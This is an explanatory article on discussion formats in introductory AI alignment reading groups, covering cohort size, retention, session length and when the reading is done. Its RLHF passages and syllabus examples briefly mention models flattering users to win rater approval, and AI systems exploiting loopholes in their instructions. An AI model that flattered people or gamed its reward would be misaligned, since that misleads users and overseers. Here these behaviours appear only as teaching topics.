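# Discussion formats in introductory AI alignment reading groups

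## What is an introductory alignment reading group, and what happens in a session?

An introductory AI alignment reading group is a programme of several weeks in which newcomers read and discuss set texts on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Student groups run these programmes at dozens of universities, usually once a semester. Many campuses call them "fellowships", though the word here means only a place in the programme. Most of the student groups have "AI safety" in their names, a broader term that also covers deliberate misuse of AI and some policy questions. However, technical alignment makes up most of the introductory syllabus.

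Organisers divide a programme's participants into cohorts, which are small groups with fixed membership that meet every week until the programme ends. A facilitator leads each cohort's discussion and keeps time, usually without lecturing. On campus, the facilitator tends to be an older undergraduate or a graduate student who has done some research in the field. A core reading is a text that everyone in the cohort should read for that week, such as a blog post, a book chapter or a few sections of a research paper. Sometimes a recorded lecture takes its place.

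Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard topic in these syllabuses. Developers start with a language model that can already write fluently. People pick the better of two answers it gives to the same question. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people should be to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A high score means only that raters would probably approve of an answer, and they may approve because it is confident or flattering. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer syllabus of MAIA, the student group at MIT, covers RLHF in the week on "outer alignment", which concerns the gap between the goal developers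 had in mind and the goal they actually trained for.

### How the format arose

In 2020, the only regular meeting for people interested in AI safety in Cambridge, England, was a discussion group. Attendees read a paper or blog post beforehand and talked about it. Nobody had decided whether the group assumed any knowledge of machine learning. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not return, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic concepts. Learning alone was hardly easier. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to ask a researcher for a call. The forum's posts were not ordered for teaching, and calls suited confident people and took an hour of the researcher's time each.

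In November 2020 Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge working on the foundations of the alignment problem, talked with Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge and offered to put together a curriculum. EA Cambridge is the local group of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The curriculum was originally meant only as an onboarding course for the Cambridge reading group. Ngo had little time to write new material, so he put existing posts, papers and talks in a sensible order. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to create its own alignment teaching materials and failed, and one of the people behind it later attributed the difference to Ngo's use of existing material. University effective altruism groups already ran introductory "fellowships" in the same weekly small-group format.

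The first trial ran from January to March 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups, in two cohorts of five. Ngo led one cohort and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger led the other, partly so that the ten could facilitate later rounds. For the second round, that summer, Erwan expected about 50 applications and got more than 250, perhaps because much of the world was under lockdown and the programme was online. The organisers accepted 168 participants and recruited 28 facilitators. Each cohort of about five met for an hour and a half once a week for seven weeks, with about two hours of reading before each meeting. An optional four-week project followed.

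In the revised curriculum for early 2022, the second week had four core readings, estimated to take just under two hours in total: a catalogue of AI systems that had exploited loopholes in their instructions (15 minutes), the introduction to a paper on how a trained system might acquire goals of its own (30 minutes), a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (45 minutes), and two sections of a long report by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI (25 minutes).

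The new format addressed the old group's problem in two ways. Organisers grouped applicants by their existing knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, so that beginners sat with beginners. Membership was also fixed and the texts came in order, so a facilitator in week five could assume that participants had covered week two's material, which wasn't possible in open meetings. However, the programme turned away about 90 applicants, and its organisers thought they had probably rejected many good ones. The unflattering description of the 2020 group comes from the people who ran it and then built its replacement. They recall low attendance but give no figures.

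The format spread quickly because it was easy to copy. By October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) was pointing organisers to two versions of Ngo's curriculum, one with the reading done before each session and one with all of it done during a weekly two-hour meeting. The people behind the Cambridge programme later founded BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses. Any student group can reuse BlueDot's reading lists, exercises and discussion documents without asking, if it credits the source and gives its own version a different name.

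### A session in 2026

Most campus programmes for which 2026 details are public set no homework, a change from the 2021 pattern. In spring 2026, AI Safety UCI at the University of California, Irvine, offered eight weekly in-person sessions, each with dinner and an hour and a half to two hours of mixed reading and discussion. The first session covered the basics of machine learning, current trends in AI and the case for safety work. The programme is also the usual way to join the student group, but people who miss meetings can still become members if they read about half of the material on their own or complete a BlueDot course.

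Columbia's version is nearly the same. In spring 2025 the *Technical Fellowship* run by CAIAC, a student group, met in small cohorts for two hours a week over lunch or dinner, with no work between meetings. CAIAC still had an eight-week introductory reading group in spring 2026. MAIA also assigned nothing outside the weekly meeting in its summer 2026 programme. At Harvard, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* also lasts eight weeks and meets for two hours a week with a meal. In past semesters AISST received over a hundred applications and accepted about half. It asks applicants to already know what a deep neural network is and roughly how one learns, so participants in an introductory group may still be expected to know some machine learning even if they are new to alignment.

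BlueDot has kept closer to the original. In its *AGI Strategy* course, on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can), each participant reads and writes alone for three hours, then joins about eight others and a facilitator for a two-hour video call. Participants do this five times, over five weeks or, if they have the time, five days. Some campus groups also still set reading beforehand. At Georgia Tech, so many participants skipped it in 2025-26 that the organisers are considering moving it back into the session.

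A participant at Irvine spends between 12 and 16 hours on the whole programme, including reading. The BlueDot course takes 25 hours, and the 2021 programme took about the same, excluding its project. Discussion makes up roughly ten hours of each of the latter two. At Irvine, the hours of discussion depend on how long people take to read.

A session begins with a few minutes of catching up, and food if there is any. In groups that read during the session, participants read one text in silence, discuss it, and go on to the next. The facilitator has a list of questions for the week and steps in when the discussion goes off topic. The details vary a good deal. In 2021, some facilitators had participants spend the first ten minutes reading the question list, adding their own questions and voting on which to discuss. Others had a participant summarise the week's texts and then chair the meeting.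 In a week on RLHF, a facilitator might ask whether more careful raters would stop a model from flattering users or only teach it to flatter them more subtly. Participants can discuss this without mathematics, but they won't get far unless they understand what the reward model does.

Many campuses also run a policy programme, which is often shorter. Northwestern University's AI Safety & Governance student group planned four or five Thursday evenings of 60 to 90 minutes, with food, for its *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*. A six-week AI policy course at Yale admitted more than 40 students in fall 2025, according to the Yale Daily News article *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*.

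The number of groups is known only roughly. Kairos, a nonprofit that funds and mentors their organisers, describes a worldwide network that has grown from a few dozen groups to "nearly 100". That figure comes from *Head of Groups*, a Kairos job advert with a September 2026 deadline, but Kairos was already using the same phrase in 2025, so it may well be out of date. Kairos also reports that its mentoring programme grew from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, though this counts people, not campuses. In the United States, Chin and Rodskog (2026) found groups at 37 of the top 100 universities (*Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*). None of these figures shows how many groups run an introductory programme in a given semester.

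### What a session is for

The texts are free online, but most people don't read them on their own, which is the most obvious reason for meeting. Many participants in the 2021 round said the weekly appointment got them through the reading, an effect organisers call accountability.

Talking also exposes misunderstandings that a reader would not notice alone. One participant in 2021 had thought the literature on deceptive AI was a fancy way of describing distribution shift, the familiar problem of a model receiving data unlike its training data. By the end of the seven weeks, this participant thought there was something more to it but was still confused.

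Organisers want participants to understand the arguments they read and form opinions on them. In the introduction to one of his alignment curricula, Ngo warns readers not to assume that researchers agree on the usefulness of any research direction, and advises them to work out for themselves which techniques might still help with far more capable systems. Participants can test such views in a cohort, where other people will object to them. Feedback from the 2021 round included a suggestion that facilitators press people to take explicit positions and explain the basis for them.

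Participants also make friends. Alignment can sound like science fiction, and participants in 2021 said that meeting sensible people who took it seriously made the problem feel more real. A good facilitator might point out that this is a social effect, not evidence about the problem itself. People who meet in a cohort also start projects together and tell each other about jobs.

Finally, a session helps people decide whether to work in the field. AI Safety UCI describes its programme as a first step in exploring a career in technical safety research. One participant in 2021 had been toying with such a career for five years and concluded that it was the wrong one. The programme helped that person decide, though an organiser who counts recruits would consider the outcome a failure.

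Many organisers do count recruits. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025 2026* describes the introductory fellowship as the group's way of finding talented and dedicated members. It advises other groups to look for such people deliberately and to devote their most experienced organisers' time to them. In an earlier retrospective, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, the group estimated that over 90% of its organisers and engaged members had been fellows, while fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged members.

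All of this has to fit into about two hours, and a format that suits one aim can harm another. Suppose that six people meet for two hours, read for one of them, and spend twenty minutes on food and conversation. That leaves forty minutes for discussion, or less than seven minutes of speech each, even if the facilitator never says a word. An organiser who cares most about helping people form opinions will want the reading done at home, and will then have to deal with those who have not done it. One who cares most about friendships will keep the dinner and cut one of the readings. Recruitment is harder to reconcile with helping people form opinions. Someone trying to form a view needs to hear the best case that worries about alignment are exaggerated, and has to be free to leave persuaded by it, but a group that needs next year's organisers would rather this did not happen too often. The need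 to recruit can also lead a facilitator to focus on the two keenest people in the cohort, which leaves less time for the other four.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of the evidence on how these formats work comes from retrospectives by organisers, who see many sessions but rarely have anything to compare them with. The University of British Columbia organisers write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that their goals were so vague that success was hard to measure. Surveys of participants suffer from selection effects, which are differences caused by who took part or answered rather than by the format. In 2021, for instance, 83 of the 168 people accepted filled in the final form, and those who had stopped coming were presumably less likely to. *AI safety university organizing* summarises the opinions of organisers of 13 groups on 27 questions of strategy.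 It is a useful record of what experienced people believe, but 13 is a small share of the groups that now exist. No alignment group seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to different formats. Controlled comparisons are available only from education research on other subjects. Much of that research studies students who take a course for credit and sit an exam, whereas members of an alignment cohort can stop coming whenever they like.

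## How many people should be in a cohort, and how often should it meet?

Most introductory alignment programmes start with cohorts of between five and twelve people. Size matters mainly because only one person can usefully talk at a time. In 15 minutes of whole-group discussion, five people get three minutes each on average, and eight people get less than two. If the facilitator talks for a third of that time, the eight get 75 seconds each, which is enough for a question but rarely for an argument. In 10 minutes of pair discussion, each person can speak for about five minutes, however large the cohort is, because all the pairs talk at once. However, each person hears only one other view, and the facilitator can listen to only one pair at a time, so if both people in a pair misunderstand what a reward model does, they may leave without being corrected.

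In practice, people don't share the time equally. Suppose each person speaks 70% as much as the next more talkative person. In 15 minutes among five people, the most talkative person gets nearly five and a half minutes and the quietest gets 78 seconds. Among eight, the most talkative still gets almost five minutes, but the quietest gets 24 seconds. The 70% is only an illustration, but according to Karlstad University's *Group work* (2022), a short guide for lecturers, it is mainly the quieter members who lose speaking time as a group grows, and a group of six or seven or more needs a chair. Alignment cohorts have a facilitator for this, but people still have to wait their turn, and the discussion may have moved on from their point by then.

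Absences, however, disrupt small cohorts more. If each of five members independently misses one session in five, about 6% of sessions will have two or fewer people, and about a third of such cohorts will have at least one session like that in seven weeks. With eight members, such sessions almost never happen. People also leave for good. A few of the 2021 cohorts, which started with about five people each, dwindled to nothing while others thrived. Karlstad University recommends groups of four to six, partly because a group of four or five still works after losing a member, but alignment cohorts often lose more than one.

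### Research on group size

The most relevant experiment, *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (Fay, Garrod and Carletta, 2000), studied who influences whom in a discussion. It randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each student read about a journalism student who had plagiarised part of his degree work, and ranked 13 issues by their importance to the case. The groups then discussed the case for about 20 minutes as if they were a university committee. Afterwards each student ranked the issues again, alone, according to what the group had said and agreed.

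The researchers compared these rankings to see whose view of the meeting each student had come to share, allowing for prior agreement. In groups of five, students agreed most with the people they had exchanged turns with, and the most talkative person had no special influence. In groups of ten, it made no difference whom students had exchanged turns with, and their rankings were closer to those of the most talkative person. The larger groups' discussions were also more like a series of short speeches, with longer turns (22 words on average, against 17) and fewer interruptions.

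Fay and colleagues then played the recordings to 100 other students. The listeners agreed with each other more about what the groups of ten had decided than about what the smaller groups had decided, and the most talkative speaker swayed them only when they heard a group of ten. The researchers proposed that people in a large group speak so that the whole room can follow, whereas people in a small group speak to whoever they are answering. They concluded that small groups are better for considering a range of opinions, and large ones for spreading a leader's opinion.

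Organisers who want participants to form their own views should therefore prefer cohorts of close to five. In a cohort of ten, participants may well adopt the opinions of the facilitator or of the best-read student. However, the experiment measured agreement rather than learning, and its groups met only once, without a facilitator. It also tested only two sizes, so it can't show whether a cohort of seven behaves more like one of five or one of ten.

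Evidence on learning is less clear. ASCB's *Choosing Group Characteristics*, a guide for biology teachers, reports that most studies of group size favour groups of three to five, which cooperate better and have fewer members who leave the work to others. *Three Core Concepts in Forming and Maintaining Learning Groups* summarises a meta-analysis by Lou and colleagues that found the largest learning gains in groups of three or four. Much of this research covers students who solve problems or produce something together rather than argue about a text.

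Other studies found that size made little difference to test results. *Basic life support is effectively taught in groups* randomly assigned medical students to learn resuscitation in groups of three, five or eight per tutor. Over 90% passed the practical test at every size, with similar scores. However, students in groups of eight had less practice time, were less likely to ask questions and rated their own skills lower afterwards. The reluctance to ask questions might matter more in an alignment cohort, which has no exam and depends on people admitting what they don't understand. In *Team-based learning (TBL) in the medical curriculum*, 93% of medical students at the University of Sydney said that everyone in their small team made an effort to take part, compared with 46% for the larger groups of an older format. The two formats differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to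 size alone.

Five or six people in the room seems a sensible target, based more on speaking time and the experiment by Fay and colleagues than on any measured gain in learning.

### The sizes groups use, and how many people stay

Most programmes since 2021 have started with more people than that. In autumn 2022, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment (now AISST and MAIA) put about 130 people into 13 weekly reading groups, or about ten in each. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that Georgia Tech's 16 cohorts in 2024-25 had six to eight members each. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, put BlueDot's usual maximum at eight or nine, and in December 2026 BlueDot was still advertising groups of around eight. After its 2025-26 programmes, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative advised other organisers to start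 technical cohorts with 10 to 12 people and policy cohorts with six to eight.

A program with larger cohorts needs fewer facilitators. Dividing the 130 people at Harvard and MIT into cohorts of five would have created 26 weekly groups and required another 13 facilitators. They would have been hard to find, since nearly all of the facilitators there had done research on the topic they were teaching. Georgia Tech recommends admitting extra people at the start because its cohorts often became too small and rarely stayed too large.

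The number of extra people a cohort needs depends on retention, the share of starters still attending at a stated later point. Organisers have published several retention figures, but these figures count different things.

| Programme | Setting | Figure | What the organisers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online programme, summer 2021 | Online | 71% | People who attended at least three quarters of the discussions, out of 168 accepted |
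| Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, technical, autumn 2022 | In person | About 46% | About 60 people still attending late in the term, out of about 130 |
| The same groups, governance | In person | 93% | 14 people continuing, out of 15 |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | Online | 67% | Participants who attended session 8 |
| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025-26 | Both | 50% | Final cohort size as a share of initial size |
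| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025-26 | Both | 85% | Final cohort size as a share of initial size |

The BlueDot figure comes from *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024). It doesn't show that the 2021 programme kept people better than BlueDot did, because the same attendance can produce different retention figures depending on how it is measured. In a hypothetical cohort of ten with eight sessions, five people attend everything. Two attend six sessions but miss the last one, one comes every other week, including the last, and two leave after the second week. Seven of the ten (70%) attended at least three quarters of the sessions, and six (60%) attended session 8. Eight never left, so the final cohort size is 80% of the initial one. If the organisers take the two leavers off the register before they count, attendance at session 8 becomes six out of eight, or 75%.

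The 2021 threshold was also stricter than it sounds, because attending three quarters of the programme's seven discussions meant attending at least six. And the programmes admitted different people. The 2021 organisers chose from applicants around the world, many under lockdown, whereas a campus group competes with coursework and other student societies.

Comparisons within one institution are safer. At Georgia Tech, policy cohorts kept far more of their members than technical ones, and the groups at Harvard and MIT saw the same pattern. The cause could be the material or the people who choose policy. Georgia Tech's numbers are also small (about 43 people accepted for policy over the year and about 126 for the technical programme), and it calls its attendance figures rough.

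### Working out a starting size

Georgia Tech calculates a cohort's starting size by dividing the number of people wanted at the end by the share who usually stay. About 50% stay in a technical cohort, so finishing with five or six people means starting with 10 to 12. About 85% stay in a policy cohort, so the same target requires about 5.9 to 7.1 people, which Georgia Tech rounds up to between six and eight.

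These are averages, and a single cohort can do much better or worse. Suppose each of 11 people in a technical cohort has an even chance of staying, independently of the others. The cohort will finish with three or fewer people about 11% of the time, and with eight or more about as often. A technical cohort that started with six would finish with three or fewer about two thirds of the time. A policy cohort of seven, with 85% staying, would do so only about 1% of the time. Real cohorts probably vary more, because friends tend to leave together and several people can quit after the same dull week.

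Starting with a large cohort to allow for dropouts may cause more people to drop out. In a 15-minute discussion, 11 people get about 80 seconds each, and they decide in the first weeks whether to keep coming. The groups at Harvard and MIT started with ten people and finished with an average of between four and five. Crowded early meetings could have contributed to those losses, or they could have happened anyway. Talking in pairs, or splitting the cohort in half for part of each early session, gives each person more time to speak.

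An organiser should use the group's own past figure if there is one, and the technical figure for a technical programme. A new group could reasonably start with eight people. At Georgia Tech's two rates, between four and seven would remain, and any of those sizes is workable.

### When a cohort shrinks anyway

A cohort can become too small to be worth running. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Attendance* guidance for its online programmes requires facilitators to get in touch if three or fewer people are actively attending. Participants had often told the organisers that discussions were better when more people came. Anyone who misses three sessions can stay only if the facilitator agrees.

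BlueDot merges cohorts regularly. In spring 2024 its staff reviewed past attendance to find cohorts that had become too small, and checked expected attendance to spot poorly attended sessions in advance. They moved people between cohorts or disbanded a cohort. Jones found this easier with a larger course, because more cohorts met at suitable times. Participants could also switch for a single week. They made 1,052 switching requests, and staff had to handle 15% of them by hand, often by putting someone in an oversized cohort or one with a different level of knowledge.

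People disliked having their cohort broken up. In the June 2024 course, some had to change their regular meeting time, and both participants and facilitators told BlueDot that this was frustrating. In one case BlueDot gave a cohort and its facilitator little warning and no chance to continue as they were, which Jones thinks was probably a mistake. In the spring, BlueDot had reshuffled everyone into new cohorts for the project phase, and some participants said they would rather have stayed together. It kept cohorts intact for projects in June, and the share of participants who submitted a project rose from 36% to 50%. BlueDot also introduced project templates and regular goal-setting in June, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from keeping cohorts together.

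Education research also gives some reason to keep the same people together. *Forming Groups in a Large-Enrollment Biology Class* compared university students placed in groups of three or six for a whole term. The larger groups did better on group exams, but the researchers concluded that keeping groups permanent mattered more than their size. A cohort of four that gets on well is probably better left as it is, even if another cohort has room. A cohort that is down to two or three will usually have to merge with another, preferably early and with a week's warning rather than after six weeks. A campus group could schedule two cohorts for the same evening in neighbouring rooms, so that a merger would not change anyone's timetable.

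In spring 2024, BlueDot automatically removed participants who missed two sessions in a row. Jones saw no clear improvement in attendance, but a bug had also removed some people by mistake, which may have hidden any effect.

### Weekly or intensive

The usual weekly session of 90 minutes to two hours doesn't suit everyone. In 2021, some participants wanted to keep talking for hours while others were tired after one, so the organisers decided to recommend a break halfway through. Organisers of 13 student groups leaned towards a programme of about seven weeks, without much confidence. Some of them argued for three to five weeks, saying that a shorter programme wastes less effort on people who are going to leave.

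Each extra week gives members another chance to drop out. If a programme loses 8% of its remaining members between sessions, it keeps 72% of them to the end of five sessions but only 56% to the end of eight. BlueDot added a week to its alignment course in June 2024, and attendance at session 8 was 67%, down from 71% in the previous round. Jones thinks the extra week probably caused the drop, but comparing two rounds with different participants can't establish that. A long programme also needs its best material early. Many participants at Harvard and MIT said their favourite part of the course was recent interpretability research, the study of how models produce their answers internally. It came in weeks seven and eight of ten, after many people had already left.

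An intensive course removes most of the gaps between meetings. BlueDot recommends the five-day version of its AGI Strategy course to people who can clear a week and want to move fast. Most students can't clear a week during term, but a campus group could run an intensive course in a vacation.

The best large comparison of shorter and longer courses comes from community colleges. Matheny, Dell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Track to Success?*, analysed about three million course enrolments in Tennessee, where colleges taught many subjects both in a full semester of 14 to 16 weeks and in a condensed term of six to eight. They compared the same students' results in the two formats. The condensed format cut withdrawals by 3.2 percentage points, from 6.5%, and raised pass rates by 4.9 points, from 77.1%. Many students had not realised they were signing up for a condensed course, which makes it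 less likely that the results improved because keener students chose the shorter format.

Interviews with students and staff complicated the result. Students in condensed courses concentrated on fewer subjects at a time and seemed more motivated. However, some instructors said they graded more leniently because there was less time, so the fall in withdrawals is better evidence than the rise in passes. Staff worried about how much students would remember. Some students got to know each other faster, while others said they had no time to talk to anyone. Ascendium's *New Evidence and Next-Generation Questions on Shortened Course Formats* reports preliminary findings from Virginia and Tennessee suggesting that students who take shortened courses do at least as well in the next course in the sequence, but direct tests of their learning are still lacking.

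The condensed courses in Tennessee lasted about as long as an ordinary alignment programme. The study is therefore a good reason not to stretch a programme over a whole semester, but it provides much less evidence about fitting one into five days. Participants in 2021 advised their successors to do the reading a few days ahead so that they had time to think about it, which is impossible in a five-day course with only a night between sessions. Someone who misses one session of BlueDot's course misses a fifth of the discussion in either version, but has several days to catch up in the weekly one.

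Meeting less often than weekly, or only when people ask for help, seems to work badly. The Georgia Tech organisation tried this with more advanced groups, whose members worked through a demanding programming curriculum and could ask organisers for mentorship. Of about 40 participants, two still work with the organisation, which has since replaced these groups with single workshops of two to three hours.

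### In person or online

Georgia Tech now gives priority to in-person cohorts because its organisers have the impression that engagement is easier to maintain in person, and it plans to have them take each cohort to a coffee shop between the second and third sessions. The year before, it had found online attendance a persistent problem in its programming groups. The organisers' published figures don't show whether their impression is right. About 63% of the people accepted for policy in 2025-26 were in online cohorts, against 38% for the technical programme, yet the policy cohorts kept far more of their members. Online policy cohorts may still have lost more people than in-person ones, but showing this would require separate figures for the two.

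The 2021 programme and BlueDot both report higher figures than the technical groups at Harvard and MIT, but for the reasons already given, this doesn't show that online programmes do better. Meeting in person doesn't guarantee that people stay, either. The Harvard and MIT groups both met in person in autumn 2022, but the MIT groups lost many more people. The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment suggested possible reasons, including a later start, fewer groups of friends joining together, and the lack of an office at MIT, where meetings were scattered across classrooms.

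An organiser of online cohorts can draw on people from many places, match them by background and move them to another cohort if theirs shrinks. Breakout rooms make it easy to split into pairs, and BlueDot's participants generally liked them, though they disagreed about how long the breakouts should last. But time zones make a missed session harder to reschedule, and an online cohort does less to build a local group. On a campus with enough applicants for two or three cohorts, meeting in person is the better default. Where only three or four people are interested, an online course may be the only way to find a cohort of the right size.

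## Should the reading be done before the session or during it?

If everyone reads the week's texts at home, the cohort can spend the whole meeting on discussion. Research on university courses suggests that most people won't. Cressman (2018), in *“Doing” the Reading*, reviewed studies from several disciplines and concluded that lecturers should expect fewer than a third of their students to finish the reading before class. In one sample of physics students cited there, 97% bought the textbook, but only 41% said they regularly read it before lectures and 60% said they read it before an exam. Graduate students do better. Clump and Doll (2007) found that 54% of master's students read before class and 84% before a test.

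Alignment cohorts have no exam, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. Even those may be too high, because students exaggerate how much they read. In *Why University Students Don't Read*, Hoeft (2012) found that 46% of first-semester students at a small American university said they did the reading. Only 55% of those, or about a quarter of the whole group, could show the most basic understanding of it. In *Effects of Quizzing Methodology on Student Outcomes*, Dowling (2017) objectively tested whether 98 psychology students had done the reading. More than three quarters failed, and most of the students misreported their reading. The problem also predates smartphones. According to *It's a lot to take in*, Burchfield and Sappington gave surprise quizzes to 910 students between 1981 and 1997 and found that reading declined steadily over those years.

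Chatbots have since made it easier to skip a text. A professor told Fortune (2026) that many students now just rely on AI summaries, though this is one teacher's impression. Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research* reports an eight-week study of 15 undergraduates, who would read AI summaries instead of the text. Students also summarise for each other. In *Students' reading comprehension level and reading demands in teacher education programs*, 37% of 62 trainee teachers said it was common to divide up the readings and swap summaries. A summary may be enough to follow a conversation, but it tends to give an argument's conclusion without the steps a newcomer should question.

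*Comparing the efficacy of multimedia modules with traditional textbooks for learning introductory physics content* (2008) reports that about 70% of science and engineering students at the University of Illinois rarely or never opened their physics textbook before class, even though they had to answer questions on it beforehand. But nearly as many thought the book was of little or no use. Members of an alignment cohort have more reason to read than most students, since they chose the subject and no lecturer will repeat the text to them.

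Voluntary groups report very different rates of reading before the session. An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires found that most participants in an AI safety group read the material beforehand, although almost nobody did the exercises. *Running an EA Reading Group* reports that nearly everyone at an effective altruism meetup in Boston did the reading for at least the first two meetings, though the organiser had expected nobody to. The texts and videos took about 20 minutes, and most people got through them on public transport on the way. At Georgia Tech, many participants did not do the reading, though others were extremely engaged.

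A facilitator may not notice who has skipped the reading. Cressman cites a survey of 16 classes in which only 20% of students listed not having done the reading as a reason for not participating in a discussion. A lively conversation is therefore weak evidence that people know the text.

### How the two formats work

In the pre-reading format, participants read the week's texts alone, in their own time, and start discussing them as soon as the cohort meets. Some programmes add written exercises. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course, like its AGI Strategy course, requires two to three hours of reading and writing before each video call. BlueDot also recommends this order to others. *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* (Landes, 2026) offers student societies a model advertisement that tells people to do the readings and exercises beforehand. The online *AI Safety Philosophy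 Reading Group* asks for up to three hours of preparation before a 90-minute discussion. Its organisers choose texts that give different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, so someone who has read only one will miss much of the point.

The student groups at Harvard and MIT popularized the in-session format. In spring 2022, its first semester, the Harvard group held two-hour weekly dinner meetings and never assigned reading outside them. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* describes members reading silently together for about half of each meeting, so that "everyone has always done the reading" by the time they talked. These members were already considering careers in alignment. That spring, the group also ran a version of Ngo's curriculum for newcomers, with the texts as homework. In the autumn, it moved the newcomers' reading into the sessions and ran them jointly with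 the MIT group.

In that version, people alternate between silent reading and discussion, one text at a time, and can stop halfway through a long or difficult paper to talk. The organisers' example was *Toy Models of Superposition*, which explains how a neural network can represent more features than it has neurons. Most texts take no more than 20 minutes to read. Everyone gets a printed copy, and there are copies of further readings for people who finish early.

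The organisers found that slower readers took about 1.5 times as long as faster ones. At Harvard, groups could usually wait for the last person to finish. If someone read very slowly, the organisers suggested starting the discussion anyway and encouraging that person to look at the core readings before future meetings.

Facilitators have more to manage when participants read during the session than when they read beforehand. A discussion that runs over takes time from the next text, so the organisers advised facilitators to plan how long each discussion should last and be willing to cut it off. They gave facilitators a guide with suggested times, points to raise, and the texts to drop first if the meeting ran late. A facilitator might also reasonably drop a text to continue a discussion that is going very well.

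Moving the reading into the meeting also meant rewriting the programme. The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment first expanded Ngo's seven-week programme to ten two-hour meetings, then published a version with eight. They replaced longer texts with shorter ones, removed the final project, and left out some topics, such as governance and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out a person's goals from their behaviour. The cohorts met on different days, so organisers could replace a text that the first cohorts got little out of before later cohorts reached it. This would be harder with homework, because a flat discussion could mean that the text was bad or that nobody had read it.

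### What organisers think of in-session reading

The Harvard and MIT organisers gave three reasons for preferring reading during the session to the take-home format. Participants seemed to understand the texts better, perhaps because they weren't rushing through them just before the meeting or because they could ask the facilitator about a confusion as soon as it arose. Discussions were better, possibly because the texts were fresh in people's minds. Participants also seemed more energetic. Others had worried that a two-hour meeting would be tiring, but the organisers saw no sign of this and thought that alternating between reading and talking might keep people alert.

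These impressions come from people who had run both versions, so they deserve more weight than most opinions on the subject. But nobody tested participants' understanding, and the format was not the only possible cause of the difference, since the organisers also credited good facilitators, smooth logistics, selective admissions and printed texts. Participants rated the Harvard programme highly, but there were no ratings from a group that did the same programme with homework.

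There is little sign that reading during the session keeps people coming. More than half of the participants at Harvard and MIT had left by late in that first term. The University of British Columbia group used nearly the same format, with about an hour of silent reading and then an hour of discussion, and its organisers thought their retention was strong (*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*). People leave for many reasons besides unread homework.

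Most organisers who have expressed a view still favour in-session reading. At a workshop in August 2024, about 15 organisers of AI safety groups voted on several claims, including that readings should take place in the session. Nine agreed, two disagreed, and none wanted to discuss it further. The reasons given for it were that many people don't read thoroughly at home and that reading together gives everyone the same material to refer to. But perhaps the majority of groups at the time still set reading as homework. The vote was also very small, and the organisers talk to each other and copy each other's programmes, so the nine probably didn't form their views independently.

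The format has spread since. The Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025) had two-hour sessions with no preparation, and MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* page listed the same for fall 2026. Other organisers recommended the format to Georgia Tech, which would lengthen each session if it switched.

### The pilot in effective altruism groups

The best evidence on the other side comes from an organiser of introductory effective altruism programmes who borrowed the format from the AI safety groups. About 40 people took part over two rounds. The organiser lengthened the sessions from 60–90 minutes to two hours, with roughly an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion, split into blocks of about 20 minutes.

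The feedback was mixed. People who read during the session wished they could read at home and have more time to talk. People in groups with homework often hadn't managed to prepare, and wished they could read during the session. Participants saw the drawbacks of their own format but not those of the other, so asking them which they would prefer may not tell an organiser much.

Facilitators generally preferred homework because it made them worry less about getting through all the texts, and because they disliked stopping a good discussion so that people could go back to reading. The organiser thought in-session reading might help attendance slightly, but found that people skipped sessions for other reasons too.

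The homework version also covered far more material, requiring around 300 pages for the first four sessions, or 75 pages each. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Why Don't Students Read?* gives reading speeds for an academic book of nine pages an hour for deep engagement and 35 for a general survey. At those speeds, 75 pages would take between about two hours and more than eight. Four hours of in-session reading would cover between 36 and 140 pages, less than half of the 300 even at the faster speed. But anyone who did the homework in two hours was probably not reading deeply.

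The organiser recommended in-session reading for technical texts, because people understand them better if they can discuss them immediately afterwards, and home reading for texts whose main arguments are easy to remember. The exceptions were knowledgeable and motivated people, who should read even difficult texts at home, and busy people who can't prepare, such as policymakers, who should read during the session whatever the text. The organiser acknowledged that most of this advice was based on common sense rather than data.

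Not every campus group follows this division. Harvard's AISST has run both its technical and policy programmes with the reading in session. The Brown AI Safety Team's *Spring 2026 BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2026) also sets aside an hour for reading and an hour for discussion, although many policy texts are easy to follow. Reading in session makes more sense if the main problem is that people don't read than if it is that they don't understand the texts.

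### How much time is left to talk

Suppose a cohort meets for two hours to read and discuss three texts. If the fastest readers need 20 minutes per text and the slowest needs 30, the reading takes 90 minutes and leaves 30 for discussion. In a cohort of six, that is five minutes each, less any time spent on food and greetings. The fastest readers also spend half an hour waiting or reading something else.

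The time left for discussion depends on whose reading time the organiser used. If the estimate of 20 minutes per text is halfway between the fastest reader's 16 minutes and the slowest reader's 24, the group needs 72 minutes for everyone to finish three texts. That leaves 48 minutes of a two-hour session. An organiser who doesn't know where an estimate came from should time a cohort on the first text and adjust the rest of the programme.

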